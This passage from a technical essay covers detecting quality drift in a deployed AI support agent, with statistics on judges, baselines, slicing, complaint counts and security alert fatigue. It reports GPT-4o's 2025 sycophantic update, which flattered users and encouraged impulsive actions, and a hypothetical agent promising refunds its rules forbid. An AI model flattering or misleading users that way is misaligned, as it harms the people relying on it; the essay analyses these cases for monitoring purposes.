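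The operator should also avoid adjusting for anything the agent can cause. If the agent's poor answers turn routine questions into disputes, reweighting by disputes will hide some of the harm.

### A new judge

A supplier may update the judge without notice. To check for this, the operator has the current judge regrade a fixed set of old sessions. The agent's work in those sessions can't change, so any systematic change in the grades comes from the judge.

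Using the same sessions also reduces the noise. Suppose the judge once passed 160 of 200 old sessions and now passes 146, after changing 18 passes to failures and 4 failures to passes. That 7-point difference is about 3 standard errors. The same difference between two separate samples of 200 sessions would be only 1.7 standard errors.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this into a continuous test. For every five new items, the judge also rescores one of 200 fixed examples that humans have graded, and a second alarm tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades. If the second alarm goes off before the main alarm or soon after it, the test result is that the judge has changed.

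One experiment replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The second alarm detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. The system did not attribute the change to the agent in any run, partly because the main alarm reacted only to falling scores. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores and so could trigger the main alarm. When the system could wait up to 300 items for the second alarm, it gave the right verdict in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second.

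With too few old examples, a system can attribute a change in the judge to the agent, which can be worse than missing the change. Li's system made this error in 48 of 60 runs with a simulated judge change, when it had 50 old examples and rescored one for every 20 items. It was designed to attribute the change to the judge when both the judge and the agent had changed, so the operator has to check the agent again after dealing with the judge.

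Subtracting the average change in scores may not be enough to correct for a new judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient on weak and strong proposals alike. The new Gemma version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. They recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls, then recalibrating if its scores have only shifted, rescoring if their order has changed, and rejecting the judge if it no longer distinguishes good from bad.

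Old sessions can't reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with human graders when the cases it grades change. Only human grades of recent sessions would show this.

### Changed instructions, tools and models

To check a change to the agent itself, the operator can run the old and new versions on a frozen test set with one judge. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set and on a fresh one, and counting how often the type of outcome changes:

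$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here $g(x)$ is what the agent does with request $x$, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. $D$ can reveal changes that don't show in the pass rate, for example when a new version answers 15 tasks that the old one passed to a person, and passes on 15 that the old one answered. It can't reveal an answer that goes from right to wrong, because the agent still answered, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well. When $D$ is high, the operator can read the tasks whose outcomes changed, though the change is not necessarily bad. Because agents vary from run to run, the operator should first measure $D$ between two runs of the old version.

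An operator can tell a faulty tool from faulty instructions by running the test set once with live tools and once with tool responses saved from a healthy period. If the agent does worse only with the live tools, the fault is probably in the tools.

A version log records the date and time of every change to the model, instructions, tools, judge and sampling. The operator can check it for changes near the start of the decline, as estimated by a change-point detector. A match by itself is weak evidence that the change caused the decline. If the team makes an average of two changes a week at random times and the estimated start is uncertain by two days either way, there is a 76% chance that at least one change will fall within that five-day window. After finding a match, the operator should run the old version again, if it is still available, to see whether the score recovers.

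### When to reset the baseline

Resetting the baseline makes the current level the new normal, so the operator should first know why the level changed. Good reasons to reset include a new judge, a lasting change in the mix of requests, or a new model version whose results the operator has checked and accepted. An unexplained fall in the score doesn't justify a reset, however long it lasts.

*The NIST Length Scale Interferometer* describes a similar rule for a measuring instrument. If out-of-range readings persist, staff must find and correct the cause before they delete any. In 1986 they took more than a week to trace erratic readings to a loose reflector mount. If they had recalculated the limits from the erratic readings, the limits would have widened to include them.

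Some quality programs reset the baseline after a run of scores on one side of it. *Enhancing Pediatric Obesity Management through Quality Improvement*, a clinic study with monthly data, used a run of six. In an unchanged process, such a run appears by chance after 63 scores on average, which is about five years of monthly data. With the support agent's eight-hour windows, it would appear about every three weeks. The rule would also reset the baseline to a lower level after only two days of a real decline. A run like this should therefore prompt an investigation rather than an automatic reset.

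When the judge changes, the operator can have the new judge rescore a sample of sessions from the last stable month. This gives a new baseline without waiting for new sessions. It is easiest if the team doesn't change the agent at the same time.

The person who approves a reset should be responsible for the service customers get. The engineer whose update lowered the score and whoever has to answer the alarm at night should not approve resets, because both have an interest in stopping the alarm. The approval should record the old and new levels, the cause and the evidence. Testing the new reference before using it also helps. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents, evaluates a proposed set of reference examples alongside the original set before adopting it.

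### Keeping an old anchor

Even careful baseline resets can add up to a large decline. If the operator accepts a 2-point loss three times for good reasons, the pass rate goes from 80% to 74% without anyone having approved a 6-point loss. The operator can prevent this by keeping an old anchor, a frozen record of a level that someone approved, along with the sessions, human grades and test tasks behind it.

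For the agent that loses 0.1 points a day, the first month's average is 1.55 points (1.8 standard errors) below an anchor of 4,500 sessions, and the second month's is 4.55 points (5.4 standard errors) below. A monthly comparison with the anchor would therefore catch the decline by the end of the second month, when the gap from the 30-day moving baseline would still be only 1.55 points.

US disease surveillance similarly combines the two. It uses the detectors with seven-day baselines and a method that compares recent case counts with those from the same season in the previous five years.

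The anchor comparison is meant to detect slow changes, so it can run monthly and its results can go to the person who approves resets. That leaves time to reweight the scores and rescore the old sessions before deciding whether the agent is worse. The anchor eventually goes out of date, for example when a change in the shop's refund policy makes a previously correct answer wrong. The operator should then have people grade a new set of sessions under the new policy, and run the old and new anchors together for a month before retiring the old one.

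## Why have real degradations gone unnoticed?

An alarm can't detect a decline that barely moves the score. Several times in 2025 and 2026, users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's products noticed problems that the companies' own tests had missed. Better thresholds would have helped little, because the main weakness was what the companies measured.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 25 and 26, two updates introduced bugs in how some servers chose the next token. One of these bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

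On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days after the error began, and finished deploying the fix to all platforms on September 18. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

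Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating late in the month, as complaints became more frequent. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the increase to that day's routing change.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong, particularly those users had not reported.

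During this period, the routing error sent at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users to the wrong kind of server. Once that had happened, a user's next messages would probably go there too, so some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. An average over all requests hides this pattern.

### How a local fault disappears in an average

Anthropic does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose a similar fault affects 0.8% of the support agent's sessions, and half of those that would have passed now fail. The pass rate in the affected sessions falls from 80% to 40%, but the overall pass rate falls by only 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points.

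The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to faults of this severity, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

| Share of sessions with the fault | Fall in the overall pass rate | Scored sessions needed | Time at 150 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32 points | 97,000 | 21 months |
| 5% | 2 points | 2,530 | 17 days |
| 16% | 6.4 points | 260 | 2 days |

These figures assume that the baseline is known exactly. If it were estimated from 4,500 scored sessions, no window would be long enough to detect the smallest fault this reliably.

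A large supplier might be able to score 97,000 sessions in a day. A 0.32-point drop in the pass rate would still be hard to interpret, because a rise in disputes from 33% to 34% of the support agent's sessions would cause a drop of about the same size.

If the operator scored the affected sessions separately, ten sessions would be enough to detect the fault. An alarm set at five or more failures out of ten would go off falsely 3% of the time and catch the fault 83% of the time. The faulty route carries 12 of the 1,500 daily sessions, so the judge could grade ten in less than a day if it graded every session on that route, but would need more than a week at the usual rate of one in ten. Small slices of traffic therefore need a higher sampling rate than large ones.

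Test tasks can also miss a fault that affects only a few servers. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which gives them a chance of reaching a faulty server. But if the operator sent 500 tasks through normal routing, only about four would reach the faulty servers, and the number of passes would fall by only one or two. Sending ten tasks directly to each group of servers would reveal far more. Anthropic also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one.

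### The cost of slicing

Suppose the operator divides the 150 daily scored sessions equally among 20 slices. Each slice then has seven or eight sessions a day, and its daily pass rate has a standard error of about 15 points. Testing every slice each day at the 5% level would produce one false alarm a day on average.

If a fault is severe and confined to one slice, correcting for the 20 tests delays detection only slightly. Detecting a fall from 80% to 40% then takes about 17 sessions from that slice instead of ten. A 10-point drop across all sessions would usually show in the overall score within a day, but would take about a month to show in any one slice. The operator should therefore keep the overall score and monitor the slices alongside it.

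Slicing the data helps only if the slices separate affected sessions from unaffected ones. If the operator had sorted sessions by language, a routing error that affected all languages equally would have lowered the score in every slice by the same 0.32 points, and each slice would have had only a twentieth of the data. Checking every combination isn't practical either, because five agent versions, four server types and ten languages make 200 combinations, more than the number of sessions scored in a day.

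OpenAI searched many slices at once after complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team trained models to relate hourly user retention to the software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and other features. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. The retention analysis gave this finding some support, so OpenAI stopped using those machines.

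Slicing can also help explain a change that no evaluation measures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate almost 80 times that of other responses. This concentration led OpenAI to a training reward that favored answers with such words. But the word had also spread to answers without the setting. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

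### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Changes to Anthropic's products caused a similar problem the following year. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Those that used the default setting |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
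| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Those on three recent models |

Together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but again found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

The first change was partly a deliberate tradeoff. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results with medium reasoning effort, but the company accepted the loss because answers came much faster. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, and Anthropic restored the old default.

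The second was a real gap in the tests. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept doing so at every turn. Claude then lost track of why it had chosen its approach. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A test task that runs without an hour's pause can't trigger this bug, however often the operator repeats the task.

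Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line. The postmortem does not give the number of evaluations or their margins of error, so the drop could be due to chance, though this is less likely because it appeared on two models. MarginLab's public tracker, with 50 runs a day, would have been very unlikely to detect a drop this small in four days.

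InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had also been using different builds from its customers. The company said more staff would now use the exact public build. It also promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to gradually release changes that might make the agent less capable.

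### A behavior that OpenAI did not score

In April 2025, an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic got through OpenAI's checks, even though it affected ChatGPT users generally. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that most evaluations looked good before the launch, and that a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results.

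OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and user feedback showed that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The relevant score did not exist, so slicing would not have solved this. Some of the existing scores may even have improved. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI notes that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. Similarly, if the support agent started promising refunds that the shop's rules don't allow, customer satisfaction might rise at first.

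OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good.

### Complaints as a signal

User complaints helped reveal all of these failures, but they are noisy too. Suppose one in 20 customers with a failed support session complains. The agent normally has 300 failed sessions a day, which produce an average of 15 complaints with a standard deviation of about four. If the pass rate drops to 70%, the average rises to 22 or 23, an increase of about two standard deviations. The same drop would lower the judge's daily score by about three standard errors, so the complaint count is a weaker signal, but it covers every session and doesn't need a judge.

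The fault in 0.8% of sessions would add only one complaint every four days, too few to notice in the count. But a single customer who reports Thai characters in an English answer still gives an engineer something specific to look for.

Complaints also rise for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as more customers, a widely shared post that prompts others to complain, or an easier way to submit complaints. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback command and encouraged people to use it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. A count that included these reports would have jumped even if Codex had stayed the same. The operator should divide complaints by the number of sessions and set a new baseline when the complaint form changes.

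The Codex complaints had increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025, but the main product metrics showed no immediate sign of trouble. Tibo reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but did find several smaller ones: the older hardware, a drop in performance when the software summarized a long conversation several times, and a bug that sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer. The complaints therefore had some basis, but they did not establish how much worse Codex had become.

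The investigation also missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a bug that OpenAI released on October 1 and that was still present when the team published its findings on October 31. The bug could make programs started by Codex run with different environment variables (settings read at startup) from those in the user's shell. Fitch explains that it gave no obvious error message and appeared only in release builds on certain setups. He reported it on January 8, 2026, 99 days after its release.

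### Tool calls, tokens and retries

Software can count tool calls, tokens and retries in every session without an LLM judge, so the averages are often very precise. Suppose the support agent averages six tool calls per session, with a standard deviation of three. With 1,500 sessions a day, the standard error of the daily average is 0.08 calls, so a 5% increase would be almost four standard errors.

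Such counts might have revealed Claude Code's deletion bug. Each time the software deleted reasoning, the server could no longer reuse its stored copy of the conversation and had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. An alarm on the share of text that the server reused might have gone off even if Claude Code had passed every test task.

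Checks for specific symptoms can be even more sensitive. The Codex language-switching bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Suppose the support agent had a similar bug in 0.25% of sessions, and a simple program checked every answer for unexpected languages. If the program normally flagged one session in 10,000, an alarm set to go off at two or more flagged sessions a day would give a false alarm on 1% of days and catch the bug within a day 90% of the time. The bug would lower the overall pass rate by at most 0.2 points. Anthropic added a similar test for unexpected characters after its 2025 bugs.

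However, a change in these counts may be harmless. A new version of Codex's editing tool used about 10% fewer tokens and did equally well on the team's evaluations. Lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort also saved tokens, but users noticed worse results. An alarm on token use could have gone off in both cases, and someone would have had to examine the agent's work to tell the two apart.

benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, used Claude to analyze logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions on four software projects. From January 30 to February 12, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit it made. From March 8 to 23, it read only 2.0. Users interrupted it 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the later period, up from 0.9.

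The logs show that the agent's behavior changed, but they aren't enough to identify the cause. The reading rate had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change in Anthropic's postmortem. The analysis linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, but confirmed that since February 9, Opus 4.6 had been deciding how long to reason. The work had also changed, from at most three simultaneous sessions in February to sometimes ten or more in early March.

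### What silence from an alarm shows

A month without an alarm is strong evidence against some faults but almost no evidence against others. Suppose the support agent's operator thinks there is a 10% chance that something has gone wrong. A test with a 5% false alarm rate then compares the month's 4,500 scored sessions with an exact 80% baseline and raises no alarm.

If the suspected fault would have lowered the score by 5 points all month, the alarm would almost certainly have gone off, so the lack of an alarm reduces the 10% chance of a fault to nearly zero. The fault in 0.8% of sessions would set off the alarm only 13% of the time, compared with 5% for a healthy agent, so the lack of an alarm reduces the chance only to about 9%. If the fault doesn't affect the score at all, the chance stays at 10%.

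To test which faults an alarm can catch, the operator can deliberately break a copy of the agent, for example by disabling its refund tool. The operator can then mix scores from the copy's test sessions into a replay of normal scores, first at 0.8% of the total and then at 5%, to see how widespread the fault must be before the alarm goes off.

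## How many false alarms can responders bear?

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and people may stop acting on alarms that are usually false. Network security teams have had this problem for decades, and researchers have counted the teams' alarms and interviewed their staff.

A security operations center (SOC) is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Software compares activity with a large set of rules and raises an alert when something matches. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a first tier of analysts checks the alerts, a second investigates the serious ones, and a third searches for hidden attacks. The first check, called triage, ends when an analyst closes the alert or passes it on.

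*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a 2013 attack on the American retailer Target. A $1.6 million detection system, installed months earlier, found the attackers' malware. Target's center in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, and the attackers stole customers' card data. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

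### Rare faults and false alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to network security in 2000. It follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the alarm precision, the share of alarms that point to something real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

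Here $r$ is the base rate, the share of checks in which something is wrong. The detection rate $d$ is the chance of an alarm in those checks, and the false alarm rate $f$ is the chance of an alarm in the others.

Axelsson first gives a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among 10,000 people, the test will flag the one who is sick and about 100 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

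He then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so $r$ is 0.00002. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls slightly, to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision falls to 2%.

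The same arithmetic applies to an agent with 20 scores. If the operator checks each score three times a day, a 1% false alarm rate gives 54 false alarms in 5,400 checks over 90 days. If one real drift occurs and the alarm catches it, one alarm in 55 is real, a precision of 1.8%. The table assumes the alarm catches every drift and counts each drift once.

| False alarm rate per check | False alarms in 90 days | Precision with one real drift | Precision with five |
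|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.4 | 16% | 48% |
| 0.02% | 1.1 | 48% | 82% |

As in Axelsson's network, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching only 70% of drifts would lower the share of alarms that are real from 1.8% to 1.3%, whereas cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 16%. The corrections for many scores, described earlier, work by reducing false alarms.

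Reducing false alarms this far makes real drops harder to detect, and how much harder depends on the detector. With 50-session windows, a false alarm rate below 0.02% requires a limit of 22 failures, and an agent whose pass rate has fallen to 70% would reach that limit in only 2.5% of windows. The effect on a CUSUM is much smaller. By Lorden's formula, going from one false alarm per 100 windows to one per 5,400 adds about 140 sessions, or just under a day, to the delay in detecting the same drop.

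### What "99% false positives" covers

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven centers, five of them in the UK. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey participant said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

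Most of these "false positives" were what analysts called benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched something that turned out to be legitimate. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened. One rule flags outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. Another matches the database command "drop table", which attackers use to delete data. One customer sold a piece of furniture by that name, and every sale set off the alert.

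This distinction may explain a disagreement in the research. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 18 members of security operations centers, who did not regard false positives as a major problem but did complain about the number of alerts. Analysts may not blame the tool for an alert that matched what it was supposed to match.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through managers they could reach, mostly in the security industry, and the participants described their own work from memory. The study is good evidence of the kinds of false alarm that analysts see, but it can't establish how common each kind is.

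The support agent's alarm can also go off for benign reasons, such as a night with unusually many disputes. Reweighting by request type helps prevent these alarms, and grading more sessions helps prevent those caused by chance. An operator who records only "false alarm" after each investigation can't tell which remedy to use.

### One center's 115 million alerts

Alert counts from a working center are more reliable than interview estimates. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The center averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020. The researchers worked with the center's analysts to identify what caused the alerts in the later period.

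| Cause | Share of 14.4 million alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The 0.01% consists of 1,114 alerts from three attacks. One attack, in which someone broke into a database server and used it to scan other machines, produced 1,101 of them. Precision therefore depends heavily on whether one counts alerts or incidents. Similarly, if a lasting drift sets off nine alarms, the support agent's operator will see a precision of 14% instead of 1.8%, but will still have found only one fault.

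In the later period, a system that blocks suspicious addresses handled 45% of the alerts automatically. That left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Reading them all at one minute each would take 229 hours a day.

These figures come from a single center with an unusually open research network, and they leave out alerts from other tools. The share of benign triggers is a minimum, because the researchers counted only clear cases.

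### Do false alarms cause missed attacks?

Researchers have measured how many alerts arrive and how few of them matter. They have much weaker evidence that frequent false alarms make analysts miss attacks, which is what people usually mean by alert fatigue.

Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) reports a survey in which 92% of respondents said their organization had had incidents they could trace to missed or uninvestigated alerts, though 44% said this happened rarely. The answers don't show whether analysts had stopped believing the alerts or had no time to read them. Google's Anton Chuvakin, who collected many such statistics, calls a lot of them "befuddling, conflicting and useless" in *Anton’s Alert Fatigue*.

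The Illinois records include eleven successful attacks from the period for which Yang and colleagues had alert data. Four of them raised no relevant network alert, so fatigue can't explain those misses. Users or other parties reported them instead. In the other seven cases, alerts led the center to the attack, even on days with 18,000 to 164,000 alerts. This is mildly reassuring, but an attack that nobody noticed would not be in the records.

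Responders did not always act on the alerts quickly. In the database attack, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11. Across two decades of incidents, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. and on Mondays, which suggests that staffing contributed to delays at least as much as fatigue did.

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the false positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. For the fall in accuracy, they cite analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers showed operators various alarms and recorded each decision and the operator's explanation. But a wrong decision could result from a hard alarm rather than from fatigue. To isolate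 fatigue, researchers would have to vary the share of false alarms and see whether people miss more of the real ones.

In a human-factors experiment outside security, published by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in 1995, students worked on a main task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of them roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. Someone who did this at 2% precision would answer one alarm in 50. But the experiment's alarms were far more reliable than that, and professionals with more at stake may behave differently.

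Axelsson drew a similar conclusion from older research on power stations, mills and ships. In his reading, most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He also thought that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms with low precision, even if there were few enough to investigate. Nobody had yet tested this in network security, so he presented it as a belief and called for more research.

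The experiments and field evidence make it reasonable to expect that people will neglect an alarm with 2% precision, but they don't establish the precision at which neglect starts.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

People also respond to false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive. In a SOC, an analyst typically adds an exclusion, which tells the rule not to raise an alert in some harmless situation. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied what happens to these exclusions by examining 8,234 revisions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules.

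Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. By the study's estimate, 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Maintainers were no more likely to remove an exclusion when its rule was the collection's only protection against a type of attack.

One rule watches for programs that read the part of Windows memory that holds passwords. In November 2021, a maintainer added one line to the rule's list of exceptions because a legitimate Windows program kept setting it off. The rule's structure stayed the same, so comparing rule structures would miss the change. Such additions to existing lists make up 31% of the narrowing.

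Each exclusion may be sensible when someone adds it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that people add exclusions because the noise is a nuisance that day, but removing them is no one's job. Removal also takes more knowledge, since the maintainer has to find out why the exclusion exists and whether the reason still applies.

The counts are approximate, because the software that identified exclusions was right in about 83% of the cases it flagged. The study also covers a public collection of rules rather than the rules that particular companies run. An old exclusion may still be correct, so its continued presence doesn't show that anyone missed an attack.

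An operator who raises a threshold after each false alarm creates the same kind of ratchet. Suppose the support agent's alarm starts with a limit of 15 failures per window, and the operator raises it by one after every false alarm. The first false alarm comes after 32 windows on average, the second after another 69 and the third after another 159. The limit rises from 15 to 18 in about three months. As calculated earlier, that increase triples the average delay in detecting a fall to 70%.

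False alarms wake people up, which regularly pushes operators to raise the threshold. The pressure to lower it is less regular because a missed drift triggers no alert. Operators do tighten rules after a miss if they learn about it. The Illinois center missed a case of cryptocurrency mining, wrote a new rule, and caught the next one. To balance these pressures better, operators can give every threshold increase a written reason and an expiry date, and replay past drifts through the new threshold before accepting it.

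### Grouping, ranking and context

A 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues sorts remedies for alert fatigue into automation, augmentation and collaboration, based on how people and software share the work. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI methods for screening alerts and found that only a few tested their method in a working center. Most results come from recorded or simulated attacks.

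Grouping related alerts reduces their number but can discard information. The Illinois center's software combined many scans from one address into a single alert and left out the list of machines scanned. As a result, only 52% of the later alerts identified a target. Yang and colleagues used connection logs to recover missing targets, raising the number known from 18,000 to 69,000, but the center deletes those logs after two years.

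One fault in the support agent could set off alarms on several of its 20 scores. Combining alarms from the same window into one message saves work, as it did when MongoDB grouped its change points by code version. The message should still list every affected score and link to the sessions behind it, because the pattern may help locate the fault.

Ranking keeps every alert but puts those most likely to be real attacks first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues tested five signs of a real attack in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). An alert scored higher if its rule was severe, if it was rare, if it didn't recur at regular intervals, if many other alerts affected the same machine or user around the same time, or if those alerts came from many different rules.

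The rankings were measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5. Across eight datasets, ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, ranking by the best single sign averaged 0.87, and ranking by a weighted combination averaged 0.92. The combination's scores also varied less across datasets. The data came from one company's network and four test environments, and the company's data included a simulated attack.

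Even with a score of 0.92, an analyst who wants to see 80% of the real alerts would have to read 13% of the false ones, compared with 51% when ranking by severity alone. At the Illinois center's volume, that would be about 1,700 alerts a day instead of 7,000. These estimates assume that the ranking scores of real and false alerts follow normal curves with equal spread. The test measured ranking quality, not whether analysts became less tired or caught more attacks.

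The operator could rank an agent's alarms by how many different scores fall together, and look first at the cases where two or more do. If 20 scores are independent and each has a 1% false alarm rate, two or more will trigger alarms in the same window by chance about five times in 90 days. Scores from the same sessions usually move together, though, so these coincidences will be more frequent. This simple ranking would also put a fault that affects only one score at the bottom of the list.

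Including context in an alarm can save responders time. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team had spent a long time investigating a surge of unfamiliar network traffic, which turned out to come from a new security tool that coworkers had installed without telling them. For the support agent, an alarm message could include recent entries from the version log, the current mix of requests and a few failed sessions.

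Software can also gather the context. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), language models chose searches, summarized the results and decided whether an alert was malicious. The models were significantly more accurate with this workflow than without it. The test was small. It used one invented alert, whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour", and logs from two half-hour periods, one with an attack and one without.

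### Automated triage and its errors

If a language model closes alerts by itself, its mistakes replace those of the analysts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. The agents could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each alert. The best design missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

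The agents often took a search that returned no records as proof that an alert was false. In such cases, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking agents to review their own decisions added more errors than it removed in two designs. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and the other corrected 25 but reversed 132.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, more than the other systems, but 18% of all alerts were attacks, so few of the escalations were wrong.

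That high share of attacks makes the result look better than it would in practice. Judging by the figures, the design wrongly escalated about 1% of harmless alerts. If only one alert in 10,000 belonged to a real attack, as at the Illinois center, about 99% of the design's escalations would be false. The test was also narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

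An LLM that investigates the support agent's alarms could make the same errors. It might find no failed tool calls and close the alarm, even though the agent had started giving customers wrong information. The operator can test for this by giving the LLM some alarms caused by known drifts.

### Fewer alarms, more work for each

The comparison with security is limited because the 54 false alarms come about once every 40 hours, while the nine people in Illinois faced thousands a day. The support agent's operator has time to look into every alarm unless each investigation is long, so the danger is that the operator stops trusting the alarms. At ten minutes each, 54 false alarms take nine hours a quarter. At four working days each, the time an engineer at Mozilla spent on one false alert, they would occupy more than three people full time. The operator can use these figures to set a limit on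 false alarms.

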